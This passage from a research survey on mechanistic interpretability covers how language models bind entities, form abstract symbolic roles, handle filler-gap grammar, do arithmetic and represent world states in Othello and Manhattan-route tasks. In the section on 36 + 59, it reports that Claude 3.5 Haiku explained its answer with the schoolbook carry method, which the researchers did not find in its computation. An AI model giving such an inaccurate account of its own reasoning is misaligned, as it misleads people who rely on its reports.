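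Order is a reliable guide only in short lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists of up to 20 pairs or groups. They designed interchange interventions that would lead to different answers depending on which of three methods a model might use. In a simplified example, the original prompt reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" The second prompt reads "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" The researchers copied the activations at the last token of the second prompt into the model's run on the original.

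| What the inserted activations carry | New answer to the original prompt |
|---|---|
| The place of the relevant pair in the list (second) | Jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | Ale |
| A pointer to the answer (pie) | Pie |

All three methods contributed to the answers. The place in the list decided the answer for the first and last pairs. In the middle of a 20-item list, it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma-2-2B's behaviour, and many other answers came from nearby pairs. There the model relied more on the name in the question and on the pointer. The pointer helps with questions like "Who loves tea?", because when the model reads "Tim" in "Tim loves tea", it has not yet seen "tea" and so can't store it there. A model combining all three methods predicted the language model's next-token probabilities with 95% agreement, including on longer texts with other material between the pairs.

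Entity binding is therefore reusable, but it involves more than one mechanism. This fits the earlier finding that the circuit for recalling the first object in a list works badly for the eighth. Neither study quite tests Fodor and Pylyshyn's example, because the two members of each pair come from separate sets, such as people and countries, so no word appears in both roles. A model could pass all these tests and still be unable to tell "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John".

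### Roles that any token can fill

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a task in which the same token can take either role. Each prompt gives two complete examples of a pattern and one incomplete example. The pattern is either ABA, where the third item repeats the first, or ABB, where it repeats the second. The items are random tokens, such as:

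iac, ilege, iac

ptest, yi, ptest

ks, ixe, …

Llama-3.1 70B correctly answered 95% of a set of problems that can't be solved by knowing which tokens usually occur together. Yang and colleagues found three kinds of attention head that together could produce the answers.

1. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* compare the items within an example. The second "iac" matches the first, so the head marks it as having role A. In an ABB example, the third item matches the second, so the head marks it as role B.
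2. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* work at the end of the prompt. They look back at the last item of each complete example, find role A both times, and predict that role A comes next.
3. In later layers, *retrieval heads* find the item with role A in the incomplete example, "ks", and raise its score.

The main causal test used two prompts with the same answer but different patterns.

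| | ABA prompt | ABB prompt |
|---|---|---|
| First example | iac, ilege, iac | ilege, iac, iac |
| Second example | ptest, yi, ptest | yi, ptest, ptest |
| Incomplete example | ks, ixe | ixe, ks |
| Correct answer | ks | ks |

The final item of each complete example is the same in both prompts, but its role differs. If a head's output represents the role, moving that output from the ABB prompt to the ABA prompt should make the model apply ABB to "ks, ixe" and favour "ixe". This answer is correct for neither prompt, so a head that merely carried a token or a finished answer could not produce it. The researchers calculated

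effect = (score of "ixe" − score of "ks") after the swap − (score of "ixe" − score of "ks") before it

A positive effect means that swapping activations moved the model towards the predicted answer, though not necessarily far enough to change the model's answer. The effect was positive in early layers at the last item of each example and in middle layers at the end of the prompt, where the first two kinds of head should operate. To find the retrieval heads, they used two prompts with the same pattern but reversed the items in the incomplete example. Swapping activations between these prompts changed which token the model favoured, and this effect came from later layers.

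The heads also seem necessary. When Yang and colleagues disabled the highest-scoring heads of any one kind, the probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero. When they disabled the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers instead, they had to disable almost all the heads in the model to do as much damage.

The roles are not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the first two kinds of head carry some information about the specific tokens. But a probe trained to tell ABA from ABB on one set of tokens was over 98% accurate on entirely different tokens, so part of each output represents the pattern independently of the tokens. A harder problem is that role A always belongs to the first item of an example and role B to the second, so the tests can't distinguish an abstract role from a label such as "matches the first item". Either would be reusable, but such a label is less abstract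 than a variable in algebra.

Twelve other models gave mostly similar results. All the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models did almost perfectly with ten examples and had the three kinds of head in the expected order. GPT-2 models did poorly and had no robust symbol abstraction heads. Yang and colleagues also found the three stages in two other tasks, which involved sequences of letters and pairs of words with the same or opposite meanings. For letters, the heads that mattered were often the same as for ABA and ABB. For word meanings, many of the heads were different. The overlap with ABA and ABB was low, and some correlations were negative.

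*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, a 2026 conference paper by Wessel, traced the same three stages in three model families. A prompt with no examples does not specify which pattern to continue, and accuracy was 1%. Inserting activations from prompts with examples raised it to 56%. With one example in the prompt, the same procedure raised accuracy from 17% to 88%. Activations from the second stage also worked when the two prompts had no tokens in common. In another experiment, Wessel supplied the pattern as a list of numbers, which largely replaced the second stage and raised accuracy without examples to as much as 86%. This is good evidence of composition because the rest of the circuit could use a part that came from outside.

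Yang and colleagues conclude that neural networks can acquire abstract reasoning "only by developing their own form of symbol processing". If so, Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that reasoning needs symbols, but wrong that engineers must build them in. The experiments show that some networks developed reusable roles without having them built in, but not that a network without such roles could never solve these problems. The three-stage plan also isn't the only possible one. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, small models trained from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns formed symbol abstraction heads but replaced the other two stages with a different operation.

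### A signal shared between sentence types

Evidence from ordinary grammar comes from sentences such as "I wonder what the lion ate". "What" stands for the thing eaten, but it comes before the verb, leaving nothing after "ate". Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place after the verb the gap. Other constructions work similarly, including clefts such as "It was the gazelle that the lion ate". Many linguists believe that they all share an underlying structure. A model might instead learn each construction separately.

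*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) compared pairs of sentences with and without a filler such as "who". "I know who the man liked" can end there, while "I know that the man liked" needs an object such as "him". In three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, the study used distributed alignment search to find a single direction in the model's activations that distinguishes the two cases. Swapping the sentences' activations along this direction makes the model predict a full stop instead of "him", or the reverse. The study then tested the same direction on constructions not used in the search.

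Swaps using a direction found on some of the seven filler-gap constructions usually had a clear effect on the others and a much smaller one on two control tasks. One control was subject-verb agreement, where the related words are about as far apart as in the filler-gap constructions. The other required the same choice between a full stop and "him", but the choice depended on whether the verb takes an object. This second control helps rule out the possibility that the direction is just a signal to end the sentence. In sentences with one clause, the difference from both controls was statistically significant at every position.

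Transfer was weaker in several cases. One was between sentences about people ("who") and sentences about things ("what"), even within one construction, although standard grammatical theory treats the two alike. Directions found in other constructions also helped less with relative clauses ("the boy who the man liked"), embedded questions ("I know who the man liked") and topicalization ("The bagel, I liked") than with the rest. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that a model learns dedicated mechanisms for constructions it encounters often, and reuses them for rare constructions that are similar. Their explanation for topicalization would be that it is rare but resembles none of the common constructions. This account is plausible, but seven constructions are too few to establish it. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) cites topicalization as a typical example of such reuse, although it was an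 exception in the original results.

The most informative exception is longer sentences such as "I know who the woman said that the man liked", where the filler and the gap are in different clauses. If a model processed these by using its one-clause mechanism repeatedly, the directions found on short sentences should work throughout. They worked at the start, before anything shows that the sentence will be long, but their effect dropped at the first verb and recovered only gradually, becoming clear again at the second verb.

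These experiments therefore show that models reuse a signal across types of sentence. They show little about composition, because each intervention changed only one signal without recombining it with others. The weak transfer across clauses is some evidence that the signal is not a part models can reuse inside a larger structure. All the sentences were English and built from templates, so the results may not hold for natural text or other languages.

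### Shared concepts and intermediate steps

Some researchers study what features do. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that seems to stand for a particular concept. Beckmann and Queloz describe a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was active for descriptions of the bridge in several languages and for pictures of it, and was most active only when the bridge was actually present. When researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. The feature therefore affects what the model writes, and it is strong evidence of reuse. But the altered model brought every conversation back to the bridge instead of combining the concept sensibly with others, so this test doesn't show composition.

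Features can represent operations as well as things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. According to *Paper of the Day*, a summary of the research, the same features help find a word's opposite in English, French and Chinese. The model combines language-specific and language-independent circuits, and the language-independent ones are more prominent than in a smaller, less capable model. One comparison can't establish a trend, but Feng and Steinhardt's binding tags also became more consistent in larger models.

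The circuit a model uses can depend more on the task than on how the input is written, so reuse across ways of writing doesn't imply reuse across tasks. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) compared circuits in five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The circuits for calculating "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" were similar, although the two prompts share almost no symbols. The circuit for spelling out the expression in words, without calculating it, was different.

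Kisako and colleagues then looked for a circuit that arithmetic and grammar might share. In "(2 * 3) + 1", two numbers form a group inside a larger expression, much as "cute cat" forms a group inside "cute cat sleeps". The circuits for identifying the group were still largely separate, and circuits from one domain did not support the task in the other. This is evidence against a general-purpose mechanism for nested structure, but it isn't conclusive because the tasks also differed. The model had to identify what to calculate first in the arithmetic task and the most important word in a group in the language task.

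The clearest example of composition in Claude 3.5 Haiku is how it names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model could first identify Texas and then recall that its capital is Austin, or it could rely on a direct association, since Dallas and Austin often appear in the same texts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* found intermediate features for Texas. Replacing these with features for California changed the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", which a direct association between Dallas and Austin can't explain. The second step found the capital of the substituted state, so the parts can be combined and used with new contents.

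The experiment does not rule out a direct association between Dallas and Austin. The model may use both routes, with the California features strong enough to outweigh the direct one. Removing the Texas features without replacing them would be a better test. If the model still answered "Austin", it would have another route to the answer.

Feng and Steinhardt's capitals task avoids this difficulty. No text could have taught the model to associate an arbitrary Alice with Bangkok, but it answered Bangkok after the researchers swapped the countries' tags. The model must have connected Alice to a country and the country to its capital. This is evidence of two-step composition in a second model family. The task is easier than the Dallas question, though, because the prompt names the country instead of leaving the model to supply the intermediate step.

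## Do language models add numbers by an algorithm or by many small heuristics?

Schoolchildren learn an exact method for adding numbers of any length. They add the digits in each column from right to left and carry a 1 whenever a column reaches 10. A language model could have learned the same algorithm, or it could have memorised sums from its training text. Researchers who looked inside models found something in between, and they disagree about how organised it is.

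### Votes from single neurons

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues give the best-known account in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on short problems such as "226 − 68 =". These models represent each number up to some limit (about 1,000 in Llama3-8B) as a single token, so they must produce the whole answer in one pass through the network. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP layers in the second half of the network compute the answer.

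Each MLP layer contains thousands of neurons. When an input activates a neuron, the neuron adds a fixed list of numbers to the residual stream, which can raise the scores of certain tokens. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for nearly full performance. They plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of numbers and saw simple patterns. One neuron was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others were active for certain remainders, such as when the first number was even, or for certain digit patterns. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such rule, but a match only had to score above 0.6, so the labels are approximate.

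In this account, each neuron supports many candidate answers to 226 − 68, and the model outputs 158 because that answer has the most total support. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". To test it, they disabled all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on the problems that the rule covered, and by less on other problems. It did not fall to zero, partly because other rules still supported the right answer. Disabling just 25 neurons per layer, drawn from all the rules that applied to a given problem, brought Pythia-6.9B's accuracy close to zero. This was true from the earliest point in training when the model could do arithmetic well, so there is no sign that the heuristics replaced an earlier method.

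### Working out 36 + 59

Researchers at Anthropic traced 36 + 59 through Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 and found two main pathways. One estimates the size of the answer, with features for "near 36" and "near 60" activating a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other computes the last digit, with a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activating one for "the sum ends in 5". Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 closest to 92.

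In a simplified example, the candidate answers are the numbers from 0 to 199. One cue adds 5 points to every number from 88 to 97, and another adds 5 points to every number ending in 5. Only 95 gets points from both cues, so it has the highest total.

| Candidate | Range cue | Last-digit cue | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 85 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 92 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 95 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Only 95 gets both votes, while 28 numbers get one and 171 get none. Turning the scores into probabilities gives

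p(95) = e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + 28e⁵ + 171) ≈ 84%

If each cue adds only 2 points, 95 is still the most likely answer, but its probability drops to 13%, and a little interference could put another number ahead. Nikankin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers from Llama3-8B. More heuristic neurons applied to the problems the model got wrong, but in total those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support.

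The method never carries a 1. The estimate of 92 already includes the ten from 6 + 9, and it leads to the right answer as long as it is off by less than 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, Claude answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became that of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 gave 91, where the same logic predicts 92, so the pathways are separable, but not perfectly. When asked how it got 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which the researchers did not find in the computation.

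Rules as narrow as "6 plus 9" arise for a structural reason. In a simple MLP layer, a neuron adds a contribution from each number and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. If a neuron is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because the second two pairs together have the same total contribution as the first two. A neuron therefore can't detect "the sum is 5" in one step, and the model first needs intermediate features for particular combinations of numbers.

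### Clocks and separate digits

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and found that the activations for a number a are approximately

C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …] for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

where C is a fixed matrix. The first term grows steadily with a while the others go round in circles, so the numbers lie on a helix. Each value of T works like a clock face with T marks. On the face with ten marks, 36 points to 6 and 59 points to 9. Moving the hand 9 marks on from 6 leaves it at 5, the last digit of the sum. On the face with a hundred marks, the same operation ends at 95.

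To test whether the models use this helix, the researchers changed one number in a sum and ran GPT-J on it, replacing the activations for the changed number. Inserting the real activations for the original number raised the score of the original answer by 8.34. Inserting the helix approximation of those activations raised it by 7.21, and an approximation without circles raised it by 3.09. They concluded that the models add by rotating the circular parts of the helix, a method called the Clock algorithm. However, they could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers' helices into the helix for the sum, and they accept that the Clock may be one of several methods the models use.

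A third description is that the model handles each digit separately. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for neurons sensitive to the units, tens or hundreds digit, then swapped one group at a time between two sums. For example, if the original sum is 347 + 231 = 578 and the source is 261 + 512 = 773, swapping the units group should give 573, with the 3 taken from the source and the other digits unchanged. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of cases for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. The rates were lower in the 70-billion-parameter version, between 15% and 33.5%. In the 8-billion-parameter model, each digit's group included about 60% of the neurons in a layer on average, so the swaps show that the digits can be separated but not which neurons compute each one.

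| Account | How 36 + 59 becomes 95 |
|---|---|
| Bag of heuristics | Many neurons for ranges, remainders and digit patterns support 95 along with other numbers |
| Rough size and last digit | "Near 92" and "ends in 5" fit only 95 |
| Clock | The faces with 2, 5, 10 and 100 marks show 1, 0, 5 and 95 |
| Separate digits | 6 + 9 gives 5, 3 + 5 gives 8, and a carry from elsewhere makes the 8 a 9 |

These four accounts largely describe the same computation at different levels. For example, a neuron that is active for sums ending in 5 is a heuristic in the first account, part of the last-digit pathway in the second, a reader of the ten-mark face in the third and a member of the units group in the fourth. Baeumel and colleagues examined some of their highest-ranked neurons and found that the units group included one for even results and the hundreds group included one for results from 900 to 999.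 The sample was small, but it suggests that many of the heuristics are parts of a digit-by-digit system.

The accounts conflict over carries. Baeumel and colleagues identified the digit groups using sums that involve no carries. They then took the units-digit activations from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, and inserted them into 347 + 231. The model's output shifted mostly towards 572, and much less towards 582, which would include the carry. Digit groups alone would therefore give 85 for 36 + 59 instead of 95. A rough-size pathway could supply the missing ten, but the evidence for that pathway comes from Claude, while the evidence for digit groups comes from other models. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes a stage in the layers of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct where information about carries emerges, which also suggests that something outside the digit groups handles them.

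They also conflict over whether the parts amount to an algorithm. A clock hand turns the same way for every pair of numbers, whereas separately learned rules may have gaps. Nikankin and colleagues found such gaps, where some neurons stayed inactive on problems their rule should cover. Anthropic's researchers found features for sums beginning with 9 or 95, which don't fit on any of the clock faces. The Clock therefore seems to summarize much of the computation well, but not all of it.

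### The same neurons in other formats

In July 2026, researchers tested whether the heuristic neurons depend on how a problem is written. They gave Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. Accuracy varied greatly with format. The smallest model got 21% of multiplications right in symbols, 48% in words and 73% in code.

They identified the important neurons separately for each format and selected those that appeared in all three lists. For addition and subtraction, keeping 100 to 500 of these shared neurons per layer and disabling the other neurons in the late MLP layers preserved almost all of the model's performance in every format. Disabling only the shared neurons quickly destroyed performance, while disabling the same number of random neurons had little effect. The neurons also mostly kept their roles across formats. In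 Llama-3-8B, 54% of the labelled addition neurons belonged to exactly the same families of rules in all three formats, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

The researchers then reran symbolic problems that Llama-3-8B had answered wrongly, replacing the shared neurons' activations with those from a successful run on a problem written in words or code.

| Activations copied into the failed run | Errors repaired |
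|---|---|
| About 50 shared neurons per layer, addition and subtraction | Over 97% |
| Shared neurons, multiplication | 80–85% |
| Shared neurons, division, from word problems | About 90% |
| As many random neurons, any operation | Almost none |

Division from code to symbols gave less consistent results, and copying more neurons sometimes made them worse.

The random control shows that a disturbance of the same size is not enough to repair an answer. It doesn't show what the successful run contributed, because that run had already reached the right answer. Using a successful run on a different sum as the source can distinguish between two explanations. If the neurons carried only a general signal to calculate properly, this mismatched run should repair the error as well as a matched one. If they carried information about the result, it should fail or pull the model towards the other sum's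 answer.

The repair probably transfers most of the answer, in pieces, rather than the ability to compute it. Nearly four-fifths of the labels on the shared addition neurons describe the result, such as its range or remainder, rather than the numbers being added. The repair shows that the late layers can use the same pieces whatever the format, but it doesn't show why the failed run lacked them. The cause may lie in the earlier layers and attention heads that process the problem, which the interventions didn't change. Late activations are also not always interchangeable between contexts. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) edited the answer's digits at the last token of three-digit sums. Directions that worked in one context failed in another until the researchers rotated them with a learned map.

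Calendar questions provide stronger evidence that a computation transfers. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model added 6 and 8 to get 14, then turned 14 into February in later layers, even though it represents months in a circle and could have moved six places around it. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from such a question into an ordinary sum, the model answered with the intermediate number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases. It never answered with a month. If the copied activations had carried the finished answer, they would have favoured a month, such as February in the August example.

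The method also worked on some questions that the model got wrong. For "twenty months after October", the transplanted activations gave 30, the correct sum, so the mistake came from converting 30 into a month. Across these wrong answers, the correct sum appeared in 63% of interventions. Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in one layer, which the model also used for weekdays, hours and plain sums. The neurons fell into clusters, each computing the sum on a clock face of a different size. This connects the two descriptions that seemed most different, because the clock is made of small groups of neurons like those in the bag of heuristics.

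Anthropic's researchers found that the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped predict the year 1995, because the year is 1959 plus the volume number. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

Heuristics need not be brittle. Nikankin and colleagues doubt that any single heuristic generalises to all results, and they are probably right, but several heuristics together can. A table for the hundred possible pairs of last digits, together with a size estimate that is off by less than 5, is enough for all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Llama3.1-8B gets 98% of these sums right. The table and the estimate track what makes the answer correct, so together they meet this report's definition of a transferable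 constraint for changes of format.

Last-digit rules learned in base 10 often support the wrong answer in base 9. GPT-4 did poorly in base 9, as it would if it relied on such rules, but those tests did not look inside the model. *Addition in Four Movements* also cites findings that models good at ordinary addition did badly with unfamiliar symbols, and that they sometimes treated A + B differently from B + A, whereas the column method would give the same result in either order.

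### Longer numbers

Most of this internal evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters that give the whole answer as one token. Combining a rough estimate of the sum with its exact last digit cannot be the whole method for longer numbers, because the estimate must be off by less than 5, which is about 5% of an answer near 95 but 0.5% of one near 950. With twenty digits, no plausible estimate is precise enough, so a model has to write the answer in several tokens and get each one right.

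Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked leading models from 2025, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to add two random numbers with 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer in every model that did not run code. Most models already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. Newer models may do better, and a model that can run code rarely needs to add by itself, but the errors are evidence of how the models add.

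Two kinds of error, one of them misalignment, accounted for 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 63% of GPT-5's and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one had shifted sideways by a few places. GPT-5 made mostly misalignment errors. It splits numbers into tokens of three digits, and it did better when the numbers' length was a multiple of three. The mechanisms found in small models can't explain misalignment, because they add numbers that are each a single token, so there are no columns to misalign.

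The other kind of error is a close carry, where a column adds up to 9 and the model carries anyway, or adds up to 10 and it fails to carry. These errors seemed to occur independently, so longer sums are more likely to contain one. With a 2% chance of error at each borderline column, a sum with ten such columns comes out right 82% of the time. A model that follows this pattern has a method that works in each column most of the time. If it had instead memorised short sums, there would be no reason to expect the first 15 digits of a long answer to be right.

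Writing from left to right makes borderline columns harder. In 445 + 356, the hundreds digit depends on whether the tens carry. The tens digits add up to 9, so they carry only if the units do, and the model has not yet written the units digit. Baeumel and colleagues examined Gemma 2 9B, which writes one digit per token. At the step where the model produces the hundreds digit, they found a large group of neurons for the hundreds, a smaller one for the tens and none for the units. A model that uses only the next column to predict a carry would write 7 here instead of 8. This one-column limit can't explain every close-carry error, since some happen where a column's own digits add up to 10, which guarantees a carry.

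Models that write several digits keep track of carries in some form. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) examined sums of several numbers and found that the activations cluster by the digit the model is about to write, and within each cluster by the carry coming in from the right. Errors are most common between clusters, as expected if the model represents a column's total imprecisely. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), accuracy generally fell as the numbers got longer, but among numbers of the same length it did not fall steadily as the chain of carries grew.

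## Does a model trained on sequences learn the system that produced them?

Many texts leave out facts that the reader has to keep track of. A list of moves in a board game, for example, doesn't show the board, even though the position of the pieces determines which moves are legal. A model trained on such lists might work out the position from the moves and apply the rules to it, in which case it would have a world model. Or it might only learn which moves tend to follow which others.

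It is hard to tell whether a model trained on ordinary text has learned the system that produced it, because nobody can write down the full state of the world that a newspaper article describes. For games, street maps and planetary orbits, a short program can compute the exact board, street corner or planetary position at every point in a sequence, and researchers can compare that state with the model's activations and predictions.

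### The board inside an Othello model

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on discs that may have changed colour several times.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start. The training data didn't include any description of the board, colours or rules. On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Othello has four possible first moves, and a version trained without any of the games that began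 with one of them still had an error rate of only 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the result.

The researchers then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20% of squares wrong. Non-linear probes, which were small neural networks, got as few as 1.7% wrong.

This result didn't impress Melanie Mitchell, who argues in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that a powerful probe might itself compute the board even if the activations held only a compressed list of the moves. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same warning.

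Two other results from the original study partly answer this objection. The non-linear probes got at least 25% of squares wrong on a copy of the network with random weights, so they could not compute the board from just any activations that preserve some information about the moves. The trained network might still store the moves in a more convenient form.

The second result is stronger. Li and colleagues adjusted the model's activations until the probe's output changed for one square. They then compared the model's most probable moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors both the legal moves it missed and the illegal moves it included. The model averaged 2.68 errors per position without the adjustment and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Unlike Sutter and colleagues' misleading non-linear maps, which were trained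 to produce the required answers, the Othello probes were trained only to identify the state of the board, so they could not have learned which adjustments would produce the right moves.

Mitchell changed her mind after Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that linear probes work after all. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, they relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the current player's point of view, instead of black, white or empty.

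Suppose, for example, that the activations have a value of +1 along one direction for the current player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and a value of +1 along another direction on Black's turns and −1 on White's. A disc is black when the two values are equal. Their sum is 0 for white discs and either +2 or −2 for black ones. No single cut-off on this or any other weighted sum separates the colours, but the first value alone separates "mine" from "yours".

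| Method | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess the most common state of that square at that point in the game | 61.8% |
| Linear probe for black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear probe for black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe for mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe's score means little without two reference points. The floor is the score that simple inputs already allow, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The result is

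share of the available range = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For Othello, the guessing accuracy of 61.8% can serve as the floor. The ceiling is 100%, because the moves determine the board completely. The linear probe for black and white covers about 35% of the range between them, and the linear probe for "mine" and "yours" covers 99%.

Linear directions also made the model's representation of the board easier to edit. Nanda and colleagues turned an opponent's disc into the current player's by adding the "mine" direction to the activations in each layer, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and reduced errors from 2.73 to 0.02. Because these edits are so simple, it is unlikely that the probe, rather than the model, is computing the board state. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the interventions show the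 model has a board representation that plays a role in prediction, but adds that calling it a world model does not establish understanding.

### How the model computes the board

A model can represent the board accurately without a simple method for computing it. In 2024, as Mitchell recounts, student researchers examined how Othello-GPT's neurons update the board and found many separate rules, each covering a small area. For example, one neuron seemed to follow the rule that if A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 become "yours". Some rules are wrong on some boards, and some contradict one another, but together they almost always produce the right board. The students conjectured that the model has no short general algorithm. Mitchell compares such a model to Ptolemy's epicycles, the many added circles that ancient astronomers used to predict the planets'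 motions.

This objection concerns a part of the computation that the interventions did not test. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the model's method as two steps, updating the board and then using it to find legal moves. Editing the board bypasses the first step. The success on unreachable boards therefore shows that the second step transfers to new cases, but it does not show whether the local rules would compute an unusual board correctly.

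Mitchell doubts that these rules could be adapted to a board of 10 by 10 squares. She may be right, but the existing model can't be tested on that board because it has no tokens for the extra squares. A fairer test would be to train it further on the larger board and measure whether it learns faster than a model trained from scratch.

The two-step account, in which the model computes the board and then the legal moves, is also incomplete. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the model often had the right legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board. Late in the game, few squares are empty and a larger share of them are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough to predict them. Yet editing the model's representation of the board still changed its predicted moves correctly in late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors. The model probably uses both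 the board and some simpler rules.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, every model predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Prior training on ordinary language gave no consistent advantage.

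The researchers looked for linear maps from one model's activations to another's, instead of using probes. The mapped activations were 69% to 97% similar to the other model's, which the researchers consider considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier studies provided.

It seems weaker to me-

 because two models can have similar activations if both merely keep track of the moves played. The comparison also used versions trained on only 20,000 games. On random games, the BART and Mistral versions each predicted an illegal move about a third of the time, yet one of the maps between them reached 97% similarity. Such high similarity therefore doesn't require an accurate board.

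### A map of Manhattan with impossible streets

Predicting legal moves is sometimes much easier than tracking the state of the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all the columns are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, will pick a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Two different boards may have the same legal moves until hundreds more discs have been dropped.

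They therefore tested longer continuations, using routes through Manhattan on a map with 4,580 intersections. Each sequence gave a starting point, a destination and the turns between them, and transformers learned to predict the next turn. One model trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with distances varied to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks.

The researchers used two tests. In the compression test, two routes lead to the same intersection with the same destination, so a model with a correct map should allow the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the routes lead to different situations, and the model should allow some continuations after one but not the other. The researchers also simulated detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one.

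| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes with a 10% chance of a detour at each turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

All three models predicted a legal next turn almost 100% of the time, and linear probes recovered the current intersection in at least 91% of cases. But two of the models handled detours badly, which could not be seen from either result. When each turn had just a 1% chance of a detour, only 69% of the shortest-route model's routes were valid.

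Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk model. The map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Adding errors at the same rate to routes from the true map produced a much more accurate map, so scattered mistakes don't explain these flaws.

But the model with this incoherent map handled detours well, so an incoherent map does not always make a model brittle. The compression test is also strict, because a single mismatch among 30 sampled continuations counts as a failure. If each continuation had an independent 2% chance of a mismatch, a model would pass only 55% of the time, close to the random-walk model's score of 0.50.

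The failures of the other two models are easier to interpret. A shortest route contains no detours, so a wrong turn creates a prefix that seldom or never appeared in training, much like "abaa" in the strings of a's and b's. A model with a correct map would still have handled the detour, but these models failed, so what they had learned worked mainly on efficient routes.

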